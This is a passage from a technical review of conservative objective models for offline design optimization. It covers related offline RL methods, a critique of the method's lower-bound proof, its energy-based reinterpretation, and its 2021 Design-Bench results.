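A COM uses gradient ascent to find the inputs whose predictions it lowers. The ascent moves directly towards the few inputs with inflated predictions, which random samples in a space of 5,126 controller weights would almost never hit. It finds only peaks within fifty steps of a data point, so high predictions farther away receive no direct penalty.

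CQL had also adjusted α automatically in some experiments. Kumar and his co-authors adjusted it with a Lagrange multiplier for robot control and set it by hand to a fixed value for video games. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fixed values often lie between 1 and 10.

### Penalizing states from a learned model

CQL lowers the values of unseen actions, but only in states from the log. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) extends the penalty to unseen states. It learns a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. It then simulates short sequences of steps from logged states, lowers the values of the simulated state-action pairs and raises those of the logged ones. COMBO is closer to a COM than CQL is, because it penalizes the points that the current policy reaches inside a learned model.

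COMBO also has a partial remedy for missing data. Its table solution is

Q(s, a) = target − α · (ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)) / m(s, a)

where ρ is the density of simulated pairs, d the density of logged pairs, and m the density of a mixture of both, on which the method computes the squared error. Because the mixture includes simulated pairs, m is positive wherever the simulation goes, and the formula no longer divides by zero there. The price is that the targets for simulated pairs come from the dynamics model and contain its errors. A COM has no separate source of estimated scores for the designs that the ascent reaches.

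Yu and colleagues tested COMBO on tasks that required new behaviour. In one, the log came from a simulated two-legged robot that had learned to run, and the researchers changed the rewards to favour jumping. COMBO scored 5,309, while the best sequence in the log scored 1,809 and CQL scored 741. In a task where a robot arm had to close a door, COMBO succeeded 98% of the time and CQL 37%. COMBO's lead was smaller when a four-legged robot had to run at a new angle, 2,777 against 2,473. The researchers attributed COMBO's advantage to less conservative value estimates, but COMBO also trained on simulated data that CQL lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism.

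COMBO's penalty can also be too conservative. *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations* (2023) notes that the penalty applies to all simulated data, which lowers values at unseen states in proportion to its weight.

### Evidence of excess pessimism

When CQL appeared, it scored two to three times as high as earlier methods on several logs that combined runs from policies of different quality. Its weakness is that a large α hides the best option, as in the table of three designs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a general drawback of pessimism, since the policy avoids poorly covered regions even if the true value there is high.

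Researchers have proposed many milder versions. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) cites six from 2021 to 2024 and adds another, CPQL. CPQL computes each target from several consecutive logged steps, which brings the learned values closer to those of the behaviour policy, so a small α is enough. The table below compares CPQL's total scores on three groups of tasks with those of plain imitation of the log and two earlier milder methods, MCQ and EPQ. MCQ uses a mildly conservative backup, and EPQ applies the penalty only where the log covers too few actions.

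| Tasks | Imitation | CQL | MCQ | EPQ | CPQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots (15 logs) | 744 | 1,010 | 1,188 | 1,194 | 1,252 |
| Robot hand (8 logs) | 94 | 94 | 124 | 129 | 167 |
| Mazes (6 logs) | 120 | 304 | 278 | 326 | 398 |

On the robot hand, CQL did no better than imitation. Less pessimistic methods beat CQL in most cases, but MCQ did worse than CQL on the mazes, so reducing pessimism doesn't always help. These methods also differ from CQL in other ways, and the comparison comes from the developers of CPQL.

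Kim and Oh also varied α on a simulated walking robot. Small changes in α changed CQL's scores sharply and CPQL's much less. When they let a CQL-trained agent continue learning by acting, its performance dropped at first, and it dropped more for larger α. More pessimism isn't always safer in their theory either, because their bound on the shortfall from the best policy can grow as α increases.

Some researchers doubt that penalizing values is the only solution. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, mentions rescaling a network's internal features and periodically resetting its weights as possible replacements.

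Other work suggests that the amount of pessimism is the wrong thing to measure. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) prove that when agents must handle new variants of a task, a mildly pessimistic value function can generalize worse than a very pessimistic one if the mild one breaks a symmetry of the best solution. For example, the best way for a robot arm to reach a target may be the same in every direction except for a rotation. If the logged data covers some directions better than others, the penalty will be uneven, and equivalent directions will get different values. Their experiments with CQL and another offline method on an arm task with this symmetry supported the theory.

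The same distinction matters for a COM, because lowering all its predictions by the same amount does not change the search. In the table of three designs, by contrast, setting α = 1 reversed the order of A and C but did not change the average over the data.

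## Does the training guarantee predictions below the true score?

Trabucco and colleagues claim in their abstract that a COM's predictions lie at or below the true score for out-of-distribution inputs, and in their introduction that COMs "never overestimate" such inputs close to the data. Both claims rest on Proposition 1, which adapts CQL's lower bound to designs. The proposition covers only an average, requires a sufficiently large penalty weight, and has an error in one step of its proof. A small example also shows that the bound can fail for every penalty weight.

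### What Proposition 1 states

The guarantee is

E_μ[f̂(x)] ≤ E_μ[f(x)], if α is sufficiently large

Here f̂ is the surrogate after unlimited training, and E_μ is the average over the designs that gradient ascent reaches from all the data points. The proof needs several assumptions.

The most important one is about how a network changes during training. A gradient step that changes the prediction at one design x′ also changes the predictions at other designs, because they share weights. The neural tangent kernel measures this influence:

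G(x, x′) = ∇_θ f̂(x) · ∇_θ f̂(x′)

The kernel G(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients of the predictions at x and x′ with respect to the weights θ. For a straight line wx + b, the gradient is (x, 1), so G(x, x′) = xx′ + 1. The proof treats each training step as a linear change in the predictions, governed by this kernel. The approximation is good for extremely wide networks trained by plain gradient descent in small steps. COMs use 2,048 units per layer and the Adam optimizer, and the paper doesn't check how well the approximation holds for them.

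The proof also requires the kernel to be positive semi-definite, meaning that the sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼG(xᵢ, xⱼ) is nonnegative for any real numbers cᵢ. This always holds, because the sum is the squared length of the vector Σᵢ cᵢ∇_θ f̂(xᵢ), though Trabucco and colleagues list it as an extra assumption.

The analysis next assumes that each data point is spread into a Gaussian cloud around it and that the end points of the ascent have added noise, so every design has some probability of appearing in both groups. This avoids the division by zero in the table formula. The actual algorithm adds no such noise, and the squared error in the analysed loss covers unmeasured designs inside the clouds.

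Finally, the proof limits how steep the two functions can be. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. The surrogate's constant L̂ must be sufficiently larger than the true score's constant L, because the penalty can lower a prediction only as far as the surrogate's steepness allows. Suppose the true score and the prediction are both 1 at a data point, and the true score can fall by 3 per unit. A design one unit away may then score −2. A surrogate with a maximum slope of 1 can't predict less than 0 there, but one with a maximum slope of 10 could predict as low as −9.

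Three of the paper's seven tasks are discrete, and they violate the assumption that the true score is Lipschitz. Each position in the decoded sequence holds its highest-valued letter, so the true score jumps when a different letter becomes the highest-valued, and no finite Lipschitz constant L can bound the change.

### The proof

With λ as the learning rate for the weights, the argument runs as follows:

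1. Differentiate the loss with respect to the weights and take one step of gradient descent.
2. Use the linear approximation to find the new prediction at any design x. It equals the prediction after an ordinary step, on the squared error alone, minus

   Δ(x) = λα · (E_{x′~μ}[G(x, x′)] − E_{x′~D}[G(x, x′)])

3. Note that the prediction can't fall below f̂(x₀) − L̂‖x − x₀‖ for any data point x₀, because of the limit on the surrogate's slope. The assumption that L̂ is much larger than L deals with this case.
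4. Average Δ(x) over the penalized inputs, and show that the result is never negative.
5. Conclude that every step lowers the average prediction at penalized inputs compared with an ordinary step, so that with a large enough α the final average lies below the true one.

The first three steps follow from the assumptions. The fourth and fifth don't.

### Can the penalty raise the predictions it targets?

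For the fourth step, the paper relies on the kernel being positive semi-definite. That property is not enough, as a little arithmetic shows. (Neither the COM paper nor the CQL paper contains this check.)

Take the surrogate f̂(x) = wx, whose kernel is G(x, x′) = xx′. Suppose that the data lie near x = −10 and that gradient ascent moves designs to about x = −8. The average of Δ over the penalized inputs, divided by λα, is

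(−8)(−8) − (−8)(−10) = 64 − 80 = −16

The supposed reduction is negative, so the penalty raises the average prediction at the penalized inputs. The gap in this example is −8w − (−10w) = 2w, and the penalty narrows it by lowering w, which moves every prediction at a negative x up towards zero.

What a positive semi-definite kernel does guarantee is a narrower gap. In the example, the penalty raises the prediction at −8 by 16λα and the one at −10 by 20λα, so the gap shrinks by 4λα. In general, the penalty's share of a step shrinks the gap by λα times

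E_μE_μ[G] − 2·E_μE_D[G] + E_DE_D[G]

This is a sum of the kind that can't be negative. The proof needs E_μE_μ[G] − E_μE_D[G], which can have either sign.

Trabucco and colleagues take the step from Theorem D.1 of Kumar and colleagues, which extends CQL's lower bound to Q-functions that are linear in a fixed set of features. The same example causes trouble there. Suppose there is one state and two actions, with a single feature that equals −10 for one action and −8 for the other. The log contains both actions equally often, and the policy always takes the action with −8. The average feature is −8 under the policy and −9 in the log, and the average squared feature in the log is 82. The term that the theorem declares non-negative is then

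(−8) · (−8 + 9) / 82 ≈ −0.1

Kumar and colleagues reach their conclusion by looking for the policy that minimizes this term. They set a derivative to zero and find a minimum of zero, where the policy matches the log. With a single state, that point meets their condition only if the features can represent a constant, meaning the same value for every action. Tables and linear models with an intercept can do this, so the conclusion holds for them.

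Adding an intercept does not fix the COM proof, however, because the proof replaces the theorem's projection matrix with the kernel and follows single gradient steps. With an intercept, the kernel is xx′ + 1 and the calculation becomes 65 − 81, which is again −16.

A weaker version of the fourth step does hold if the penalized inputs stay fixed, training reaches the minimum of the loss, and the network has an output bias, a number it adds to every prediction. The penalized surrogate can't have a larger gap than the ordinary one. If it did, the ordinary surrogate would have a lower total loss, because its squared error is at least as small. The bias doesn't affect the gap, so training sets it to make the average prediction over the data equal to the average measured score, with or without the penalty. The average prediction at the penalized inputs is therefore no higher with the penalty than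 without it.

### Can a larger weight always bring the average below the truth?

The weaker result compares the penalized surrogate with an ordinary one, not with the true score. To bring predictions below the true score, the penalty must also cancel any overestimation by the ordinary surrogate. Theorem D.1 gives an explicit threshold for α: the ordinary surrogate's average overestimation divided by the average reduction. Proposition 1 gives no threshold, and a team could not calculate one anyway because it would need the true scores at the penalized inputs.

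A deeper difficulty is that the penalized inputs move as the surrogate changes. In the toy problem, the data are at x = −1, 0 and 1, and the true score falls steeply after x = 1. Suppose the penalized inputs are fixed at 1, 2 and 3, where forty ascent steps on the ordinary line lead. Their average true score is −2. Training gives the slope w = 1 − 3α, and the average prediction at these inputs is 2w. At α = 2/3 the slope is −1 and the average prediction is −2, so the bound holds. But the line now slopes downward, while the three measurements rise with x, and gradient ascent from the data would move left, away from the inputs that the bound covers.

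A COM recomputes the penalized inputs at every update, which gives the slope found earlier, w = 1/(1 + 3α). Comparing the predictions with the true scores at those inputs shows whether the bound holds:

| α | Slope | Average prediction at penalized inputs | Average true score there | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.17 | 0.29 |
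| 3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.07 | 0.09 |

The overestimation shrinks as α grows but never reaches zero. This example meets the proposition's assumptions because a straight line has a fixed kernel, the true score never changes by more than 3 per unit, the line satisfies any limit above 3, and a little noise would hardly change the averages.

The general reason takes two steps. Because of the output bias, the average prediction over the data equals the average measured score when training ends. Gradient ascent with small steps never lowers a prediction, so the average at the penalized inputs is at least as high. Together these give

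E_μ[f̂(x)] ≥ E_D[y]

The bound can therefore hold only if the designs that the ascent reaches are, on average, at least as good as the data. If their average true score is lower than the data's, the surrogate overestimates it at every α. This is collapse, the case the bound was meant to cover. Exceptions are possible if training stops early, the ascent overshoots or the added noise is large, but the proof uses none of these conditions.

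The penalty can still help, since overestimation fell from 4 to 0.09 in the table. The example agrees with a more modest claim in the COM paper's introduction, that the approach "mitigates overestimation" near the data.

### From an average to a single design

Even where the bound holds, it has the same weakness as the constraint on the gap: it covers an average over all starting points, while the search uses only the best ones. In the robot controller task, the surrogate could overestimate all 128 proposed designs by 10, and the bound would still hold if the predictions for designs reached from the other 3,072 starting points were 0.42 too low.

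Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that for the design finally returned, the bound needs an additional offset. They say that it depends on L̂ and on the distance between this design and the penalized inputs reached from other data points, but they don't write it out. The Lipschitz assumptions supply a formula. If x̂ is the returned design and d is its average distance from the penalized inputs, then

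f̂(x̂) ≤ f(x̂) + (L̂ + L) · d

The distances are large in high dimensions. With normalized coordinates, two unrelated superconductor formulas are about √(2 · 86) ≈ 13 apart. Even if the surrogate's predictions changed by at most one standard deviation of the score per unit of distance, the inequality would allow an overestimate of more than 13 standard deviations. The proof needs L̂ to be large so that predictions can fall far enough, but a larger L̂ also increases the offset.

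### A fixed threshold instead of a large weight

The method as Trabucco and colleagues run it also does not ensure that α is sufficiently large. They fix the gap threshold τ, and α rises only until the average gap falls to τ. In the toy problem with τ = 0.5, α stops at 1/3, where the average prediction at the penalized inputs is 0.83 too high. The constraint compares the surrogate's predictions at two sets of inputs but does not use the true scores at the penalized inputs, so a surrogate can satisfy it and still overestimate every one of those scores.

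### Why a lower bound would not be enough

Even if a COM predicted below the true score at every design, that alone would not make the search successful. A surrogate that predicts −1,000 everywhere is a valid lower bound if all scores are higher, but it has no slope, so gradient ascent stays where it started. A surrogate that is exactly 1,000 too high everywhere is not a lower bound, but it has the same gradient as the true score, so gradient ascent takes the same steps on it as on the true score.

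The loss from trusting the surrogate satisfies f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ e(x̂) − e(x*). If no prediction is above the true score, then e(x̂) is at most zero, and the loss is at most f(x*) − f̂(x*), the amount by which the surrogate underestimates the best design. A lower bound that is tight at the best design would therefore be valuable, but Proposition 1 does not limit how much the surrogate underestimates.

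Choosing a design requires predictions that rank designs in the right order. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) proves that a surrogate has the same best designs as the true score if it equals an increasing function of the true score, even if their values differ. A search with a fixed number of gradient steps needs slightly more than the right order, because applying an increasing function to the score keeps the direction of each step but can change its length.

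Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, turn this into a measure of error. They call a design near-optimal if its true score is within ε of the best. The ranking error is the probability that the surrogate scores a random near-optimal design no higher than a random worse one. If every such pair differs by at least γ in true score, the surrogate can misrank a pair only if its error on one of the two designs is at least γ/2. It follows that

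ranking error ≤ (4/γ²) · (mean squared error on near-optimal designs + mean squared error on the rest)

Accurate predictions on both groups would thus be sufficient, but low error on the dataset isn't, because the dataset may contain no near-optimal designs.

Lyu and colleagues prove a bound with four terms for a surrogate trained on pairs of designs labeled with which one is better. Three terms are standard in learning theory and cover the error on the training pairs, the flexibility of the model and the sample size. The fourth measures how far the training pairs are from the pairs that matter, and it grows with the distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. They also trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs for a two-variable test function with three peaks. An ordinary regression surrogate missed one peak, while their ranking method recovered all three. The ranking errors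 of all the surrogates they compared rose with distance from the data.

They also conclude that learning to rank has provably better guarantees than regression, but their theorems don't establish this. Their bound for regression has no term for the distance between the data and the near-optimal designs. Its proof treats the training data as if half of them came from the near-optimal group, which an offline dataset lacks. They also compare only upper limits on error, and a smaller upper limit for one method doesn't prove that its actual error is smaller. If the true score varies continuously, pairs of designs on opposite sides of the ε boundary can have arbitrarily close scores, so γ is zero and the regression bound gives no useful limit on the error.

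Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, ask where a surrogate has to be accurate. They start from earlier impossibility results, including one by Balkanski and Singer, who constructed a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict these functions well on average from a modest number of samples, and anyone who can query them can minimize them efficiently. Yet no algorithm with only a modest number of samples can reliably find a point whose value is less than about 1/2 above the minimum. The position of the minimum depends on how the function groups its input variables, and the samples almost never reveal the crucial part of that grouping. Accurate prediction on average is therefore not enough for offline optimization, whatever search method is used.

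Qian and colleagues show that accuracy along the path of the search can be enough. For a method that follows gradients, they require the surrogate's gradient to be within ζ of the true gradient at every point the search visits. If the true function is convex and the search is gradient descent within a bounded region, the average of the points it visits after T steps is within

(G + ζ) · D/√T + ζ · D

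of the minimum, where G is now the largest slope of the true function and D is the width of the region. The surrogate's values don't appear in this condition. For a search that uses only slopes, a surrogate could be far too high or far too low and still meet it.

The toy problem lets us compare the two kinds of accuracy because, apart from its kink, the true score is concave. Beyond x = 1 the true slope is −3. The ordinary line has slope 1, an error of 4, and the penalized line at α = 1/3 has slope 0.5, an error of 3.5. No α brings this error below 3, because the penalty can flatten the line but not turn it downward. Between −1 and 1, where the ordinary line has the correct slope, the penalty at this α introduces an error of 0.5. For x between −1 and 3, the term ζ · D is 14 at α = 1/3, more than twice the range of true scores, which is 6.

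Like the condition on α, the requirement on gradients involves the true score along the search path, so a team with only a fixed dataset can't verify it. Qian and colleagues make the same point about the design method they built on the theory, saying that the theorems motivate the method but don't imply it.

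## Does the penalty also teach the model where the data lie?

In the lower-bound argument, the penalty is a correction to predicted scores. Beckham and Pal (2023) argue in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model* that it also trains the network to recognize which designs resemble the data. If so, a high prediction can mean that a design is good or merely that it is typical of the data.

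### Learning a density from energies

An energy-based model is a network that gives each input x a single number, the energy E(x), which defines a probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Inputs with low energy are likely. Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible inputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a DNA sequence of eight letters, the total has 65,536 terms, which a computer can add. For a superconductor formula, it is an intractable integral over 86 dimensions.

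Training can avoid computing Z. To make the data more probable, a program changes the weights θ in the direction

E_p[∂E/∂θ] − E_D[∂E/∂θ]

where E_p is an average over inputs drawn from the model. This raises the energy at the model's own samples and lowers it at data points. Where the model assigns too much probability, its samples outnumber the data and the energy goes up. The two pushes cancel when the samples have the same distribution as the data.

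The usual way to draw samples is Langevin dynamics, which moves an input downhill in energy and adds random noise z_t at each step:

x_{t+1} = x_t − (ε²/2) ∇E(x_t) + ε z_t

The noise keeps the samples from all settling at the lowest points. Over a long run of small steps, they visit each region roughly in proportion to its probability. Kim and colleagues note that this often takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and training needs new samples for every update.

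Geoffrey Hinton's contrastive divergence (2002) shortens sampling by starting each run at a randomly chosen data point and taking only a few noisy steps. As *Hitchhiker's guide on the relation of Energy-Based Models with other generative models* (2024) describes, the program then updates the weights using the difference between the average energy gradients at the end points and at the data. The short runs bias the gradient, but the method often works well. It can also be unstable. Du, Li and colleagues report in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model* (2021) that training on this difference alone often produces an energy function that is hard to sample from.

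### How a COM matches an energy-based model

Let the surrogate's prediction be the negative energy, f̂(x) = −E(x). The COM penalty then becomes

α · (E_D[E(x)] − E_μ[E(x)])

which is the contrastive divergence loss multiplied by α. The squared error also has a probabilistic meaning. Up to a constant, ½(f̂(x) − y)² is the negative log-probability of the score y under a normal distribution with mean f̂(x) and variance 1. Together the two terms describe a joint model of designs and scores:

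p(x, y) ∝ p(y|x) · p(x)^α

| Conservative objective model | Energy-based model |
|---|---|
| prediction f̂(x) | negative energy −E(x) |
| squared error | fit of p(y\|x), the score given the design |
| raising predictions at data points | lowering the energy of the data |
| lowering predictions at penalized inputs | raising the energy of samples |
| 50 steps of gradient ascent from a data point | short noisy run from a data point |
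| penalty weight α | weight on modelling the designs |

Gradient ascent has no noise, so it is not a true sampler. *Cooperative Training of Descriptor and Generator Networks* (2016) explains its relation to Langevin sampling through a temperature that divides the energy. As the temperature falls to zero, the noise disappears and Langevin dynamics becomes descent to the nearest energy minimum. In a COM, that minimum is a peak of the prediction, which fifty steps of ascent may not reach.

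The penalty has the same gradient as the log-probability only if training treats the samples as fixed. The workshop version of COMs did not, which adds a term to the gradient that moves the end points towards lower predictions. The corresponding term that Du and colleagues use moves the samples the other way, towards lower energy and therefore higher predictions.

The surrogate may also fail to define a probability distribution. On the toy problem's line f̂(x) = x, exp(f̂) grows without limit, so Z is infinite. A network with leaky ReLU units is linear far from the data and has the same problem if it keeps rising there. The penalty acts only near the data, so it does not rule this out.

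Contrastive divergence keeps adjusting the model until its samples match the data, whereas a COM only has to bring the gap down to τ. If the ordinary surrogate's gap is already at or below τ, the network learns nothing about where the data lie.

By Beckham and Pal's definition, the probability of a design is proportional to the exponential of its predicted score, so a design predicted to score one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely. They describe the probability as proportional to the score itself, which would allow negative probabilities because predicted scores can be negative.

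### One output with two meanings

The squared error is lowest when f̂(x) = y(x), while the density term is lowest when f̂(x) = log D(x) plus a constant, where D(x) is the share of the data at x. Both conditions can hold only if a design that scores one unit higher is about 2.7 times as common. Good designs are usually rare, and most Design-Bench tasks remove the best ones from the data, so the two terms tend to conflict.

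The three designs from the comparison with conservative Q-learning show the effect. The penalized inputs there had fixed shares μ. If they come from the model's own distribution p instead, the same derivation gives

f̂(x) = y(x) − α · (p(x)/D(x) − 1)

Since p depends on f̂, the equations need a numerical solution:

| Design | Share of data | Measured score | Prediction, α = 1 | Prediction, α = 10 | Prediction, very large α |
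|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| C | 0.25 | 3 | 2.18 | 1.54 | 1.40 |

At α = 1 the predictions still rank the designs correctly, but the gap between the best and worst has shrunk from 2 to 0.65. At α = 10 the worst design has the highest prediction because it is the most common. For very large α, the predictions depend only on how common the designs are, so B and C tie although their scores differ.

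A team using a COM therefore shouldn't read its output as an expected score. To estimate a proposed design's score, the team needs a second model trained only to predict scores, such as the ensemble of ordinary networks in the workshop version.

### Noisy sampling and a second network

Beckham and Pal propose two changes. Their "stochastic" COM replaces gradient ascent with Langevin dynamics, which follows the slope of the prediction with added noise, so that the samples spread over the whole learned distribution.

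Their "decoupled" COM uses separate networks. One is an energy-based model of the designs, p(x), and the other is an ordinary surrogate f̂_ω trained only on the scores. The search samples from

p(x) · exp(w · f̂_ω(x))

where w sets how much a high predicted score counts against being unlike the data. Each Langevin step adds the slope of log p(x) to w times the slope of f̂_ω. A team can change w without retraining, whereas changing α means training a new COM. For the density they could also use a COM with a large α, which they found more stable to train than a standard energy-based model.

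### The spiral experiment

Beckham and Pal tested the three versions on points along a spiral in the plane, and they count only points on the spiral as valid. The score is highest at the centre, which is not on the spiral, so the ideal samples lie on the spiral's innermost part. (Their printed formula, Σ exp(xᵢ²), is lowest at the centre, so a minus sign seems to be missing.)

The energy network had one hidden layer of 256 units. Training used runs of 100 steps, and samples were generated with runs of 50,000 steps from random starting points. The experiment compared α = 0, which is plain regression, with α = 50, which puts most of the weight on modelling the designs, and showed two training runs for each.

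| Version | Search | Networks | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original COM | gradient ascent | one | gathered at a few peaks |
| Stochastic COM | Langevin | one | more varied, but hard to get both on the spiral and near the centre |
| Decoupled COM | Langevin | two | mostly on the part of the spiral nearest the centre, at a modest w |

Beckham and Pal also plotted the slope of the stochastic COM's prediction as arrows, which pointed to the centre of the spiral at α = 0 and to the data at α = 50. They tried other values of α, including small ones, but none produced samples with both properties, which they attribute to the shared network.

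The experiment supports the claim that a strong penalty teaches the network where the data lie, but it is a weak test of COMs as a design method. The results are pictures of samples, without scores. The researchers also set α by hand, and their search was a thousand times longer than a COM's and did not start from the best known designs.

COMs address overestimation, which is not the problem in the spiral, because the true score is highest at the centre. The centre is a bad answer only because the researchers count it as invalid. In the additive example from Design-Bench, the best design is also an untested centre, but there the search should find it. Keeping the search on the data helps when unfamiliar designs are impossible to build, but it hurts when they are new combinations of good parts.

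### Choosing the weight on the score

The toy problem shows what separating the models changes. A normal distribution fitted to the data at x = −1, 0 and 1 has variance 2/3, so its log-density is −0.75x² plus a constant. The ordinary surrogate is still f̂(x) = x, which fits the measurements exactly, unlike the penalized line. The search then favours designs with a high value of

−0.75x² + w · x

which peaks at x = 2w/3. At w = 1.5 the peak is at x = 1, the best true score. At w = 3 it is at x = 2, where the true score is −2, and at w = 4.5 it is at x = 3, where the true score is −5. The density gives the search a place to stop, which the straight line never did, but the three measurements don't reveal which w is right.

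At w = 1.5, the noise would spread Langevin samples around x = 1 with a standard deviation of 0.82, so half would lie beyond the kink and about 11% beyond x = 2. This variety is useful if a team can test 128 designs and keep the best, but it is a drawback if the team can build only one.

The density prevents a bad choice only if it falls fast enough. Suppose a false peak has a predicted score 10 units higher than a good design. At w = 1, this difference multiplies the peak's relative probability by about 22,000, so the density there must be more than 22,000 times lower to compensate. The second network has no penalty, so it can still overestimate scores and mislead the search where the density model is inaccurate.

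Separating the models also brings back a generative model of the designs, which Trabucco and colleagues had wanted to avoid. Beckham and Pal expect better results from a density model trained by score matching, which learns the slope of the log-density directly and needs no sampling during training. Using such a model with a separate predictor would resemble classifier guidance, in which the predictor steers a diffusion model, a network that generates examples by gradually removing noise. Kim and colleagues describe classifier guidance as less common in offline design than guidance without a separate predictor, probably because it requires extra training and the search may exploit the predictor's errors. *Robust Guided Diffusion for Offline Black-Box Optimization* steers a diffusion model with a predictor, but also uses information from the diffusion model to correct the predictor, which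 is unreliable away from the data.

### Later methods with a separate energy

Several later methods estimate a design's score and its familiarity separately, though they don't test Beckham and Pal's argument directly. ARCOO, a 2023 method by Lu and others, trains an ordinary surrogate and an energy model, which learns to give low energy to good designs in the dataset and high energy to the points that noisy gradient ascent on the surrogate reaches from them. The COM penalty compares nearly the same two groups, but ARCOO uses the comparison to train a separate output and leaves the predicted scores alone. Because the samples follow the surrogate's slope instead of the energy model's, the energy is not a true density. It measures whether a design looks more like the data or more like the places where the search goes wrong.

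During the search, ARCOO multiplies each step by a factor that is large where the energy is typical of the data and falls to zero where the energy is typical of the ascent's end points. The search therefore slows as it moves away from the data, even if the predicted score is still rising.

Zhu, Lu and colleagues, in *Constrained Offline Black-Box Optimization via Risk Evaluation and Management*, apply the idea to problems where some designs break a rule, such as a strength limit. Their network, COOREM, has shared early layers and separate outputs for the score, unfamiliarity and rule-breaking. They argue that a conservative model lowers its prediction for both unfamiliar and rule-breaking designs, so a low prediction doesn't show which problem a design has. That matters because the search should turn back from unfamiliar designs but move quickly past familiar ones that break a rule. COOREM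 found valid designs on all five of their tasks, while a conservative-model baseline found none on three of them. The two methods differ in too many ways for this to show that the separate outputs caused the improvement.

Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of ARCOO's energy model more directly in *Diversity-Driven Offline Multi-Objective Optimization via Nested Pareto Set Learning*, which applies it to problems with several competing scores. They ran their method with and without the energy model and compared the hypervolume, which measures how good and how varied the proposed trade-offs are. With the energy model, the hypervolume rose from 5.49 to 6.43 on a robot control task and from 5.72 to 6.52 on a sequence design task. On the other three tasks the difference was at most 0.03. They did not compare the energy model with a single network that represents both the score and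 the density.

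## How well did the method do on benchmarks, and has that held up?

In the 2021 comparison, COMs had the highest average score of ten methods, 0.985 against 0.852 for the runner-up. Most of that lead came from two robot tasks. Without the Hopper controller task, COMs would have scored only slightly higher than two older methods.

### The 2021 comparison

Trabucco and colleagues compared COMs with nine other methods on seven tasks. Each method's score on a task was the best of its 128 designs (the 100th percentile), averaged over eight trials. The scores for the other nine methods came from the researchers' own Design-Bench project, so the same group built COMs, the benchmark and the implementations of the competing methods.

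Three of the nine baselines run gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate, which is either a single network, the lowest prediction of five networks, or their mean prediction. Three more are CbAS, Fannjiang and Listgarten's autofocused version of it, and model inversion networks (MINs). The last three are general-purpose optimizers that treat the surrogate as the true score. CMA-ES keeps a normal distribution over designs and refits it to the best samples. REINFORCE adjusts a distribution towards designs with high predictions, and Bayesian optimization searches for designs likely to improve on the best one known.

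The table shows the best-of-128 scores for COMs and four of the competitors.

| Task | Best visible design | COM | Gradient ascent, one network | Gradient ascent, mean of five | CbAS | MINs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFP | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.945 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.927 | 0.905 |
| UTR | 0.593 | 0.699 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.439 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.503 | 0.469 |
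| Ant Morphology | 0.565 | 0.944 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 0.876 | 0.913 |
| D'Kitty Morphology | 0.884 | 0.949 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Hopper Controller | 1.0 | 2.056 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 0.141 | 0.424 |
| Average | | 0.985 | 0.750 | 0.852 | 0.699 | 0.745 |
| Average without Hopper | | 0.807 | 0.704 | 0.730 | 0.793 | 0.799 |

The main results table in *Design-Bench* gives the wrong MINs scores for Superconductor, Ant and D'Kitty, repeating those of the five-network mean. The table above instead converts the raw scores that Trabucco and colleagues give in their appendix, and the converted values reproduce the average of 0.745 from 2021.

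COMs came within one standard deviation of the best score on four of the seven tasks (UTR, Ant, D'Kitty and Hopper). MINs also did so on four. COMs were the only method to beat the best visible design on every task, which is stronger evidence in their favour.

### Where the lead comes from

The overall average is a plain mean of the seven task scores. On TF Bind 8, no method can score above 1, because the full dataset contains every possible sequence. Hopper has no such limit, so the COM's score of 2.056 there adds more than twice as much to the average as a perfect score on TF Bind 8. Without Hopper, COMs lead MINs by 0.008 and CbAS by 0.014 on average.

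The COM's result on Hopper is impressive because the task has 5,126 controller weights to optimize. The COM scored about 1.3 times as high as the next-best method, the mean of five networks. CbAS and MINs ended far below the best visible design, which supports the COM paper's argument against generative models.

Two details make that margin less secure. The standard deviations over the eight trials were 0.314 for COMs and 0.454 for the five-network mean, so the difference of 0.47 is about 2.4 standard errors. In Design-Bench's tests on this task, plain gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse when the designs and scores were left unnormalized, so this one preprocessing choice had about as large an effect as COMs' lead.

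Hopper scores are also noisy. The benchmark runs each Hopper controller once in the simulator but averages 16 runs for each Ant or D'Kitty design, so the best of 128 Hopper scores partly reflects luck. If all 128 controllers were equally good and their scores varied randomly, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true average. This raises the scores of all ten methods, though probably not equally.

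The penalty's benefit over ordinary gradient ascent is clearest on Ant Morphology. All three ordinary versions scored below the best visible design, at 0.293, 0.479 and 0.445, while the COM scored 0.944. CbAS and MINs also beat the best visible design, with 0.876 and 0.913. CMA-ES had the highest average, 1.214, but its results varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 0.732.

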